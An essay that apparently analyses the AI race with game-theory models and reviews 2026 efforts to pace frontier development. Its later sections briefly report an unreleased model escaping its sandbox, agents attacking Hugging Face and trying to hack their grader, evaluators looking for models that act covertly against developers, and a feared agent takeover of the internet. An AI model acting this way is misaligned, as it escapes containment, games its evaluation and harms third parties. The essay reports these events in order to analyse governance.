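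Firing the bombs is a different game, a stag hunt, though people call both games an arms race. In the post's figures, a country that attacks a peaceful rival suffers retaliation and gets −2, instead of the 0 it would get by holding back. It prefers to strike only if the rival is going to strike, because then it gets −4 by striking and −5 by holding back.

Writers on AI disagree about which game developers are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Abraham, Kavner and Moon diagnose a prisoner's dilemma in the title of their report for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The LessWrong post's title denies that the race is one.

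### How danger changes the game

The post's model uses three quantities. W is what a developer gains by winning with an AI it can control, D is what each side loses in a catastrophe, and p is now the probability that building ends in catastrophe. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. If somebody wins safely, the loser gets −W. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the winner's system affects the outcome. These are A's average payoffs.

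| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0 | −(1 − p)W − pD |
| **A builds** | (1 − p)W − pD | −pD |

If B builds, A does better to build too. It faces the same risk of catastrophe either way, and building gives it an even chance of winning instead of a certain defeat. If B pauses, A does better to pause when (1 − p)W − pD is below 0, which happens when

p > W/(W + D)

If the probability of catastrophe is below that threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, joint restraint is an equilibrium and the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both put the danger at 10 per cent or more. If they also think catastrophe is more than nine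 times as bad as winning is good, then by their own estimates a joint pause would hold without fines.

So a higher danger from building can make restraint easier to sustain, because each side can be less sure that the other will pause. With these payoffs, A should pause once the chance that B will pause exceeds (1 − p)W/pD. When D is nine times W, A has to be certain of B if p is 10 per cent, but only 63 per cent sure if p is 15 per cent, and 44 per cent sure if p is 20 per cent. But if the two race anyway, each loses pD on average, and that loss grows with p. Philip Root reached a similar result for RAND in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), finding that adding cumulative existential risks to his model could create conditions for cooperation.

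The threshold does not depend on the loser's payoff, because a developer deciding whether to exploit a pausing rival is in no danger of losing to it. Fear of defeat therefore cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make each side harder to reassure. If the loser's payoff is −3W instead of −W, the 44 per cent in the last example rises to 62 per cent.

The payoff of 0 for joint restraint assumes that nobody minds going without advanced AI. If a joint pause deprived each side of medicine and wealth worth half of W, the threshold would rise from 10 to 15 per cent.

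Another assumption, that only the winner finishes its system, makes the picture too pessimistic. Suppose the loser finishes too, and each system has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe. A developer that builds alongside its rival then adds to the danger. Once p exceeds W/D, about 11 per cent in the same example, pausing is better even if the rival goes ahead, so the race is no longer an equilibrium.

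### What it takes to be sure of a rival

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange to mean that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals did. But the exchange doesn't settle which game they are in, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a joint pause to a joint race. Amodei's wish for enforcement could mean that he expects firms to benefit from cheating, or only that he doubts he would find out about it in time.

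Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that governments, at least, are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They use Aschenbrenner's own premises to argue against his conclusion. Suppose superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. Then a country that sees its rival pulling ahead has good reason to sabotage or attack the project before it is finished. If it can steal the work instead, the leader's advantage disappears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

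A system able to defeat any army would also be the worst one to lose control of. Katzke and Futerman argue that it could give such a military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave very little time to work out how to control it. If its makers did keep control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

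To illustrate the resulting game, they give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and that a treaty would need little enforcement.

In another example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90 per cent confident that it can control it. If it abstains, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure of China's restraint, compared with 11 per cent under the first set of payoffs. The threshold is higher because building alone turns out well nine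 times in ten here, whereas in the first set it was nearly as bad as a race. Weak verification is therefore enough only if building is very dangerous, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

Katzke and Futerman also cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare mainly because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be an easier case than most, since the data centres would be enormous and the project would be separate from ordinary uses of AI. They admit this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

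They also say that two rational states might only need to convince each other that they are rational. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia show how much the outcome can depend on that trust. In one part of their model, each firm would rather stop if the other does, stopping is permanent, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. Each also suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster with certainty. At intermediate trust, stopping at once is an equilibrium, but so is racing until disaster. At high trust, the chance that two rational firms race for ever becomes very small.

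Even where assurance is the right remedy, a partial improvement in monitoring can do harm if trust is intermediate. A firm that will soon learn of its rival's stop may prefer to wait for that news before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops early. An early stop becomes possible again only when detection is fast enough.

### Racing, pacing and hidden progress

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Later that month, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked under what conditions two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

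In this model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race), so it can slow down and speed up again. Its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or risk of disaster per unit of time, may grow as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

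In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. If two firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If they pace each other along the safety threshold, their profits grow at only g times that rate, but without risk. Racing is therefore worth more to both firms when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β). Pacing cannot last in that range, because either firm would gain by breaking away.

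Now consider a firm that is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race whatever the firm does. Slowing to the speed of safety lowers its growth by (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, so the firm slows down only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α. Between these two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the higher cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at every opportunity is not.

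When α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case that falls between these cutoffs, with a hazard that increases with distance but is equivalent to a constant 0.9. A leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it paces until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races at once. So the leader races, though both firms would do better if both paced. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so this middle region exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

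In the simpler LessWrong model, racing remains an equilibrium for any p below 1, because a developer that pauses while its rival builds does not reduce the danger. That equilibrium disappears here because a leader that slows down makes the world safer for a while.

Faster progress in safety also favours pacing, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the speed of safety. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a hazard of 0.3, which previously allowed only racing, now allows only pacing. Patience also favours pacing when the hazard increases with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race. When the hazard is constant, the discount rate does not affect the cutoffs.

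If the leader is already far above the safety threshold, however, it races forever even under the pacing strategy, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. A high hazard would do little to help developers that far above the threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress. A new system becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay, much as a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. A firm that breaks away can race unseen for the whole delay. Once its rival responds, both move at full speed, so the rival cannot close the gap. With the rates above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, their formula implies that pacing can survive no delay at a hazard of 0.5, a delay of up to 0.20 units of time at 0.7, up to 0.61 at 0.9, and any delay at 1 or above. The units are arbitrary, but the results show that secrecy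 does the most damage when the danger is moderate. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every delay, even when the hazard is high. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to report on unreleased systems, which would shorten the delay.

### When one side is behind

A leader and a laggard may be playing different games. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The team chose that figure by judgement after looking at surveys of AI researchers, which they say leave considerable uncertainty. The typical estimate for human extinction was around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent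 chance of outcomes about that bad.

The result depends mainly on how bad each state thinks catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win. Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, both states race, while in Trust, they are in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause, and in Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and a small advantage in capability usually decides the race. Under the paper's formulas, the boundary between Preemption and Trust is then the point where a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Safe Harmony begins at 8.9 times. If luck matters twice as much, the boundaries drop to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives a state less of an advantage. If instead the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, defeat is less bad and the boundaries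 drop to 0.8 and 5.9.

At the same 15 per cent risk, the LessWrong formula makes joint restraint an equilibrium only if a catastrophe would be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the threshold is only 1.6, mainly because states pause for long enough to make the technology safe and then still have a chance of winning, so they give up much less by waiting. A temporary pause may be easier to agree on than a permanent ban for the same reason.

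In another case, the frontrunner's lead is large enough that it wins 88 per cent of the time if both developers make the same choice. When catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the frontrunner does best to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard does best to race, because racing while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Reassuring the laggard that the frontrunner will pause would not help, since the laggard races precisely when it trusts the frontrunner to do so. To pause, the laggard would need to face a penalty for racing or be promised a share of the prize even if it lost.

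A model of two equal players leaves that problem out, and the real race includes several companies and states that are behind. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. *Racing to Ruin* is more encouraging. It finds an upper limit on how far firms push the technology, and that limit holds for any number of firms if each immediately sees when another stops. That result does not cover a laggard that works in secret or has much less to lose.

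They conclude modestly that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", though they think it is growing because people take the danger more seriously than before. They cite public statements by experts, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley summit and the founding of national safety institutes. Nearly all of the government action on their list dates from 2023 and 2024. None of this evidence measures how bad any government thinks a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race, and their result depends on that comparison.

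### Racing without a trap

People can race even when nothing rewards racing. Grace imagines champions playing fierce chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing doesn't make the event a chess tournament, and any of them who wants a prize is making a mistake. She also imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, when nobody knows which horses hold treasure and which hold soldiers. The other cities' hurry doesn't give a city any reason to want the biggest horse.

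Grace cares about the difference because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others. They also use it to justify giving up on coordination, because they assume their rivals are irrevocably committed to winning. If she is right that racing may be a bad move even for a selfish player, then some of the racers have misread their own interests, and somebody needs to show them the danger in what they are racing to build before anybody drafts a treaty.

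The racers might answer that they have weighed the risks and still want to race. A developer that privately puts the danger at 2 per cent is below the 10 per cent threshold, whatever public statements it signs. It may also value winning more than its critics do. An executive who expects AI to cure ageing in his own lifetime, or a government that expects permanent military supremacy, might think winning is as good as catastrophe is bad, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. As Grace observed in Time, it may hardly matter to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it can matter a great deal to the researchers and investors involved.

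*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, W is smaller and restraint is easier. Katzke and Futerman would add that the more decisive the prize, the more dangerous it is to build. That is a good reply to a government that has overlooked the danger, but it won't persuade one that has considered the danger and still expects to keep control.

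If the danger is low enough, there may be no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes an example in its mathematical notes. In a single round, two careless players get 2 each and two careful ones get 1 each, so both prefer to be careless together. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Over the whole race, two careful players can expect 59 each, while two careless ones can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Carelessness therefore leaves both worse off only if the risk of disaster is above about 13 per cent, and below that both prefer the careless outcome.

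Some people think AI development as a whole is like this. The forum post *What if we just didn't build AGI?* presented not building it as an obvious, though not easy, solution to the danger. A sceptic replied in the discussion that there was no trap. The sceptic argued that the people who build AI stand to make enormous profits but would also die in a catastrophe, so they already have a strong reason to weigh the benefits against the risks. If they press on, they do so mostly because they think extinction is less likely than their critics do, or because they care more about the benefits. On this view, the argument over AI is an ordinary disagreement about facts and values, and evidence about the risk could settle it.

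This explains the many executives who do not seem worried, but it explains less well those who say the danger is large and race anyway. It also treats a developer as responsible for the whole risk, when its decision may change only a small part. Suppose ten companies agree about the danger, and all think catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Each can raise its own chance of winning by ten percentage points by taking a shortcut that adds one point to everyone's risk of catastrophe. If winning is worth W, the added risk lowers a company's expected value by 0.09W and the better chance of winning raises it by at least 0.10W, so each company takes the shortcut. When all ten have done so, their chances of winning are back where they began, and the risk is ten points higher. The companies are in a trap even though all of them would die in the catastrophe.

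The sceptic also proposed checking whether companies lobby for limits on everybody, as they should if they really want joint restraint and feel forced to race without it. He knew of none that did. There is now some contrary evidence. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman all voiced support for pacing after Amodei's call in September 2026. Trapped companies would say this, but so could a company that preferred to race. Support for detailed terms, including inspections that the company would find inconvenient, would be much better evidence.

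Disagreement about the risk can also create a trap. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and developer A estimates the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent while developer B estimates it at 2. A would pause if B did, but B will build regardless of what A does. Knowing this, A builds too, in a race it considers ten times as dangerous as B does. Reassurance between them would not help, because A already understands B's intentions. B will pause only if evidence raises its estimate above 10 per cent or somebody makes building less attractive to it.

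## Who would pull the levers if everyone is caught in the trap?

Somebody has to set up and pay for the inspectors, courts or treaties that would make building AI less attractive. If the only ones who could do this are the developers in the race, or governments that want their own developers to win, the trap that produces the race may also keep anyone from acting to end it. This second-order problem is the strongest objection to the diagnostic defence, because a critic can accept every calculation about fines and detection and still say that nobody has a reason to act on them.

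Alexander recognizes this difficulty in *Meditations on Moloch*, where he repeatedly contrasts what is obvious from a "god's-eye-view" with what anyone can do from inside the system. It is obvious from above that all thousand fish farmers on the lake should run their filters, but each farmer controls only one. A government could make filters compulsory, but Congress is also on his list of traps. A god would want every member to think only of the nation's good, whereas "from within the system, you do what gets you elected".

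### The trap behind the trap

The economist Mancur Olson worked out the general point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone in a group enjoys a benefit whether or not they helped to provide it, each member has a reason to leave the work to others. An inspectorate that ends a race is such a benefit.

Suppose ten developers each get 1 from a race and 3 from joint restraint, and an inspectorate strong enough to secure restraint would cost 10. The inspectorate is worth funding, since the ten would gain 20 between them. But suppose each unit paid in raises the chance of setting it up by one tenth. A developer that pays 1 then gets back only 0.2 on average, a tenth of its own gain of 2. So none of them pays, and the race continues.

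If the inspectorate cost only 1.5, any one developer could pay for all of it and still come out 0.5 ahead. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". The second-order problem is therefore worst for expensive levers that benefit each payer only a little, and it may disappear for cheap ones.

Punishing a cheat raises the same difficulty, since it usually leaves the punisher worse off. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). His players could cheat, and they could punish any cheats they saw, at a loss to themselves. Because of that loss, punishing tended to die out and cheating spread. Axelrod then let players punish anyone who had failed to punish a cheat, and the norm against cheating held. But when José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model in 2005, they could make the norm collapse just by running the simulation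 for longer.

People in laboratory experiments do rather better. In one that the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi published in 1986, members of four-person groups could pay into a fund that fined whoever had contributed least to the group. Many did, and those who trusted others least paid the most. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where trust is scarce, though his subjects had little money at stake and did not have to set up the system of fines themselves.

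Companies and governments tried several levers on the real race in 2026.

| Step | What it could change | Does it bind? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops a pledge to pause (February) | Removes a limit the company had set itself | No | Yes, the policy is public |
| Employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July) | What each company expects of the others | No | There is no conduct to check |
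| Pledges to admit outside evaluators (September) | The chance of detection | Only through contracts the companies choose to sign | Partly |
| OpenAI pauses training (August and September) | The danger from its own systems | No | Hardly |
| Anthropic delays a model and adds a waiting period (November) | Its own speed | No | Hardly |
| White House accord (September) | Detection, across several companies | No, it is voluntary | Partly, through auditors |
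| US–China dialogue (September) | Communication about incidents | It sets no limit | There is no limit to check |

### Beginning with what is cheap

Ostrom's answer to the second-order problem was that people rarely build an institution all at once. Later in *Governing the Commons*, she describes a pumping race among the cities and water companies that drew groundwater around Los Angeles. Each had reason to pump as much as it could, partly because its legal right to the water would depend on how much it had used. Near the coast, seawater was seeping in as the groundwater was depleted.

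The users began with steps that cost so little they were worth taking even if nothing came of them, such as forming associations and finding out how much water there was and who was taking it. In the Raymond Basin, Pasadena sued the other users in 1937, and the court asked a state agency to establish the facts. Once everyone had the same figures, nearly all of them agreed to cuts, which the court made binding in 1944. An official then reported each user's pumping to all the others. The early steps made the later ones easier to agree on.

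The nearest equivalent in AI is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with much the same access as an employee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed putting evaluators in every leading company. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and called them the key to verifying any later promise about pace. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

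By December both companies had let evaluators in, on different terms. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun giving employee-like access by mid-October to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell well short of what Altman had promised.

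One of the four, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused. METR sets its own priorities, but its first assessment covers a single training run. Goodfire, also one of the four, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work.

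These arrangements make it more likely that someone outside will notice a problem. They do much less about the penalty, which is currently bad publicity, and the companies choose their own inspectors. The inspectors will also have little to verify about speed until the companies make commitments about it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) had already raised the question of how to ensure that such access produces anything useful.

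OpenAI also took an easy step that bears on hidden progress by releasing figures on the perplexity of its base models over time, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and OpenAI considers it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. The figures so far are OpenAI's own, but if every company published them and outsiders could audit them, a rival would find it harder to pull ahead unseen.

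All this looks like the early stages of Ostrom's story, when the water users were still counting wells. But the water users had a court that could turn an agreement into an order, and the embedded evaluators have no such court.

### "We will if they will"

Conditional promises deal with another part of the problem, the fear of paying while others don't. Suppose the ten developers each pledge 1 towards the inspectorate, and nobody collects the money unless all ten have pledged. Under this rule, a developer that refuses saves 1 but loses 2, so it has good reason to sign. But a single developer that thinks the danger is small can block the scheme. If nine pledges are enough, no single developer can block it, but each would prefer to be the one that gets the benefit without pledging.

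In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, which gave each rival a veto. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That is a fair criticism of requiring unanimity, but it doesn't apply to a pledge that takes effect once, say, the four leading developers have signed.

The company had made a different kind of retreat in February, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The policy sets out the safeguards the company thinks it needs as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

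This is good evidence for the objection. A company bound itself to a commitment, found it uncomfortable as its rivals pressed on, and dropped it, since nobody else could enforce it. The new condition, "we will stop if we are well ahead", is also of little use for escaping a race. Rivals can't meet it by stopping, as they could with "we will stop if you stop", but only by falling behind, which is what they most want to avoid.

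After February, the talk, at least, moved in the other direction. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The letter wasn't binding, but companies can't easily do without their staff. Two months later, Amodei used the letter's phrase in his essay and linked to the letter.

The executives who backed him meant different things by pacing. Altman wrote that it meant accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). According to Outlook India, Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Under Musk's version, the race would continue out of public view, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long delay between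 building a system and revealing it tempts firms to break away.

Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is another obstacle. Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said companies could begin without an exemption or new legislation. The lawyer Evan Miller agrees that they have more room than the debate suggests, and in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* he points to several existing avenues with different degrees of legal protection. So the law may explain why no formal agreement on speed has appeared, but it is a poor excuse for not discussing safety.

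### Stopping for one's own reasons

Most of the restraint that companies actually showed in 2026 did not depend on rivals at all.

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (*Time*, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, for safety and security work. OpenAI later said in an essay, summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

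A company that pauses because its own system has misbehaved would do so even without competitors, and it resumes when it thinks the problem is fixed. By early December OpenAI had released a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The pauses show that a leading company can withstand stopping for a while, though the trap argument often assumes that it can't. They don't show whether two companies would hold back together if both their systems seemed to be working.

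Anthropic's delay fits neither pattern neatly. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced steps the company was taking on its own. It had moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. It also would not use any model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after training. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that no incident or credible concern about one had caused the pretraining delay. Anthropic also did not make the delay conditional on what anyone else did.

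In a strict prisoner's dilemma, that would be a mistake. It makes more sense if slowing down benefits the company whatever its rivals do, as it did for the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the hazard was high enough. Part of the work also served Anthropic's own interest, since it included protecting the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft.

How much it gave up is in dispute. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller research projects carried on, and he accepted that they would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) supposes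 that six more generations of Claude separate the take-off of self-improving AI from the really dangerous systems. Six waits of 14 days would total less than three months. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days each time, which would total 12 to 18 months.

Nobody outside Anthropic could verify the delay directly, because only the company knew the original date. Tech Trenches complains about this at length, but also reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, before its stock market listing. This weakens the complaint, because a company that lies in a prospectus risks legal action. The blogger, though critical of Anthropic, therefore believes there was some delay. Although securities law was not written to police AI races, here it provided a little verification at no extra cost to the developers.

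The delay would count for more if other companies had slowed down in response, but there is little sign that they did. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that the leading companies, including Anthropic, had kept releasing advanced models despite the calls to slow down.

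An accident can stop the company that has it and also change what others believe. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei says this incident and AI's growing part in building its successors convinced him to slow down. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to learn much from. He also wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. If enough of them did, the race could change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt without an inspectorate. But a shock has to persuade everyone whose decisions matter, and this one did not visibly change the President's mind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins".

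### Help from outside the race

People who are not racing may have reasons of their own to pull a lever. Amodei gives an example from what he calls the race to the top. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice "almost without fail". The recruits put pressure on the industry as a by-product of changing jobs. This is close to what Olson called a selective incentive, a private reward for doing something that benefits the group.

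Amodei is describing his own recruiting, so his account calls for some caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in. He is more troubled by Amodei's admission that the method works best for the company in the lead, because staying in the lead speeds everyone up. Recruits can reward a company for a visible safety practice, but they probably wouldn't reward it for falling behind.

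Governments, unlike recruits, can impose fines and bans. They also answer to people who would suffer in a catastrophe and own no shares in an AI company. But several officials who would have to act believe they are in a race. Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect their statements in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. The administration's AI Action Plan makes "dominance in this global race" its main goal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules.

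Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, think these officials are mistaken about their own position, because AI knowledge spreads so fast that a lead soon disappears, and pulling ahead may even help the other side. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept quiet about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. If they are right, a government could regulate AI much as it regulates medicines or cars without losing anything permanent. They concede that systems able to improve themselves might make a lead last, though they doubt it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which would leave the United States freer to act first than its officials think.

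In 2026 the government mostly offered encouragement. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, pledging among other things to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company going back on a voluntary commitment would be enough to put the public at risk, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. The accord may also have weakened stronger commitments, because a common standard can raise the companies that lag behind but also gives more ambitious ones a respectable place to stop. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was backing away from that pledge.

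The dialogue between the United States and China, also agreed in September, is even more limited. When Amodei praised it two months later, he mentioned a hotline for reporting incidents and encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding, and regular contact might build the trust that matters in a stag hunt, but neither slows anyone down. Amodei's wider plan is to coordinate with China while blocking its access to advanced chips, so that American companies can proceed more carefully. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, read the plan as an attempt to curb China's development and keep it out of global AI governance. The chip restrictions that make it easier for American companies to restrain themselves may therefore also lead China to doubt that restraint.

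That leaves legislation, which Amodei now considers the only way to get all companies to comply. His proposal would let the government block the training or use of a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Critics of regulation raise the second-order problem again, this time about government. An entrepreneur quoted by Freedom Bunker objects that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it off.

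None of this was law by early December. The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-sponsor now wants stricter state laws to survive. In January the matter passes to a Democratic House. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who says states have stepped in because Congress has not. He withdrew his own safety bill earlier in the year and plans to bring it back.

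If the second-order problem were as strict as the objection implies, nobody would have supplied even the evaluators. But most of the steps people took in 2026 were easy, and no one made racing more expensive for a company that wanted to race. Ostrom's water users also started with the easy steps, so we can't tell from the year's record whether this is a slow success or a failure. Better evidence of success would be an evaluator's finding that delayed a model its developer wanted to train, or a second company delaying a model because the first had done so.

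There may be little time to wait for such evidence. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei, who wrote in September that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly". He wanted companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime, because he worried that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The users of the Raymond Basin took seven years to get from the first lawsuit to a binding judgment, even with a working court from the start.

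## Can someone offer a diagnosis and still expect failure?

Some of the people who explain in most detail how to stop the race expect that nobody will stop it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI development. In July 2026 he and his colleagues published a long plan for slowing it down. The same month, The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026) advertised an interview with him by citing his view that AI has a 70 per cent chance of leading to human extinction.

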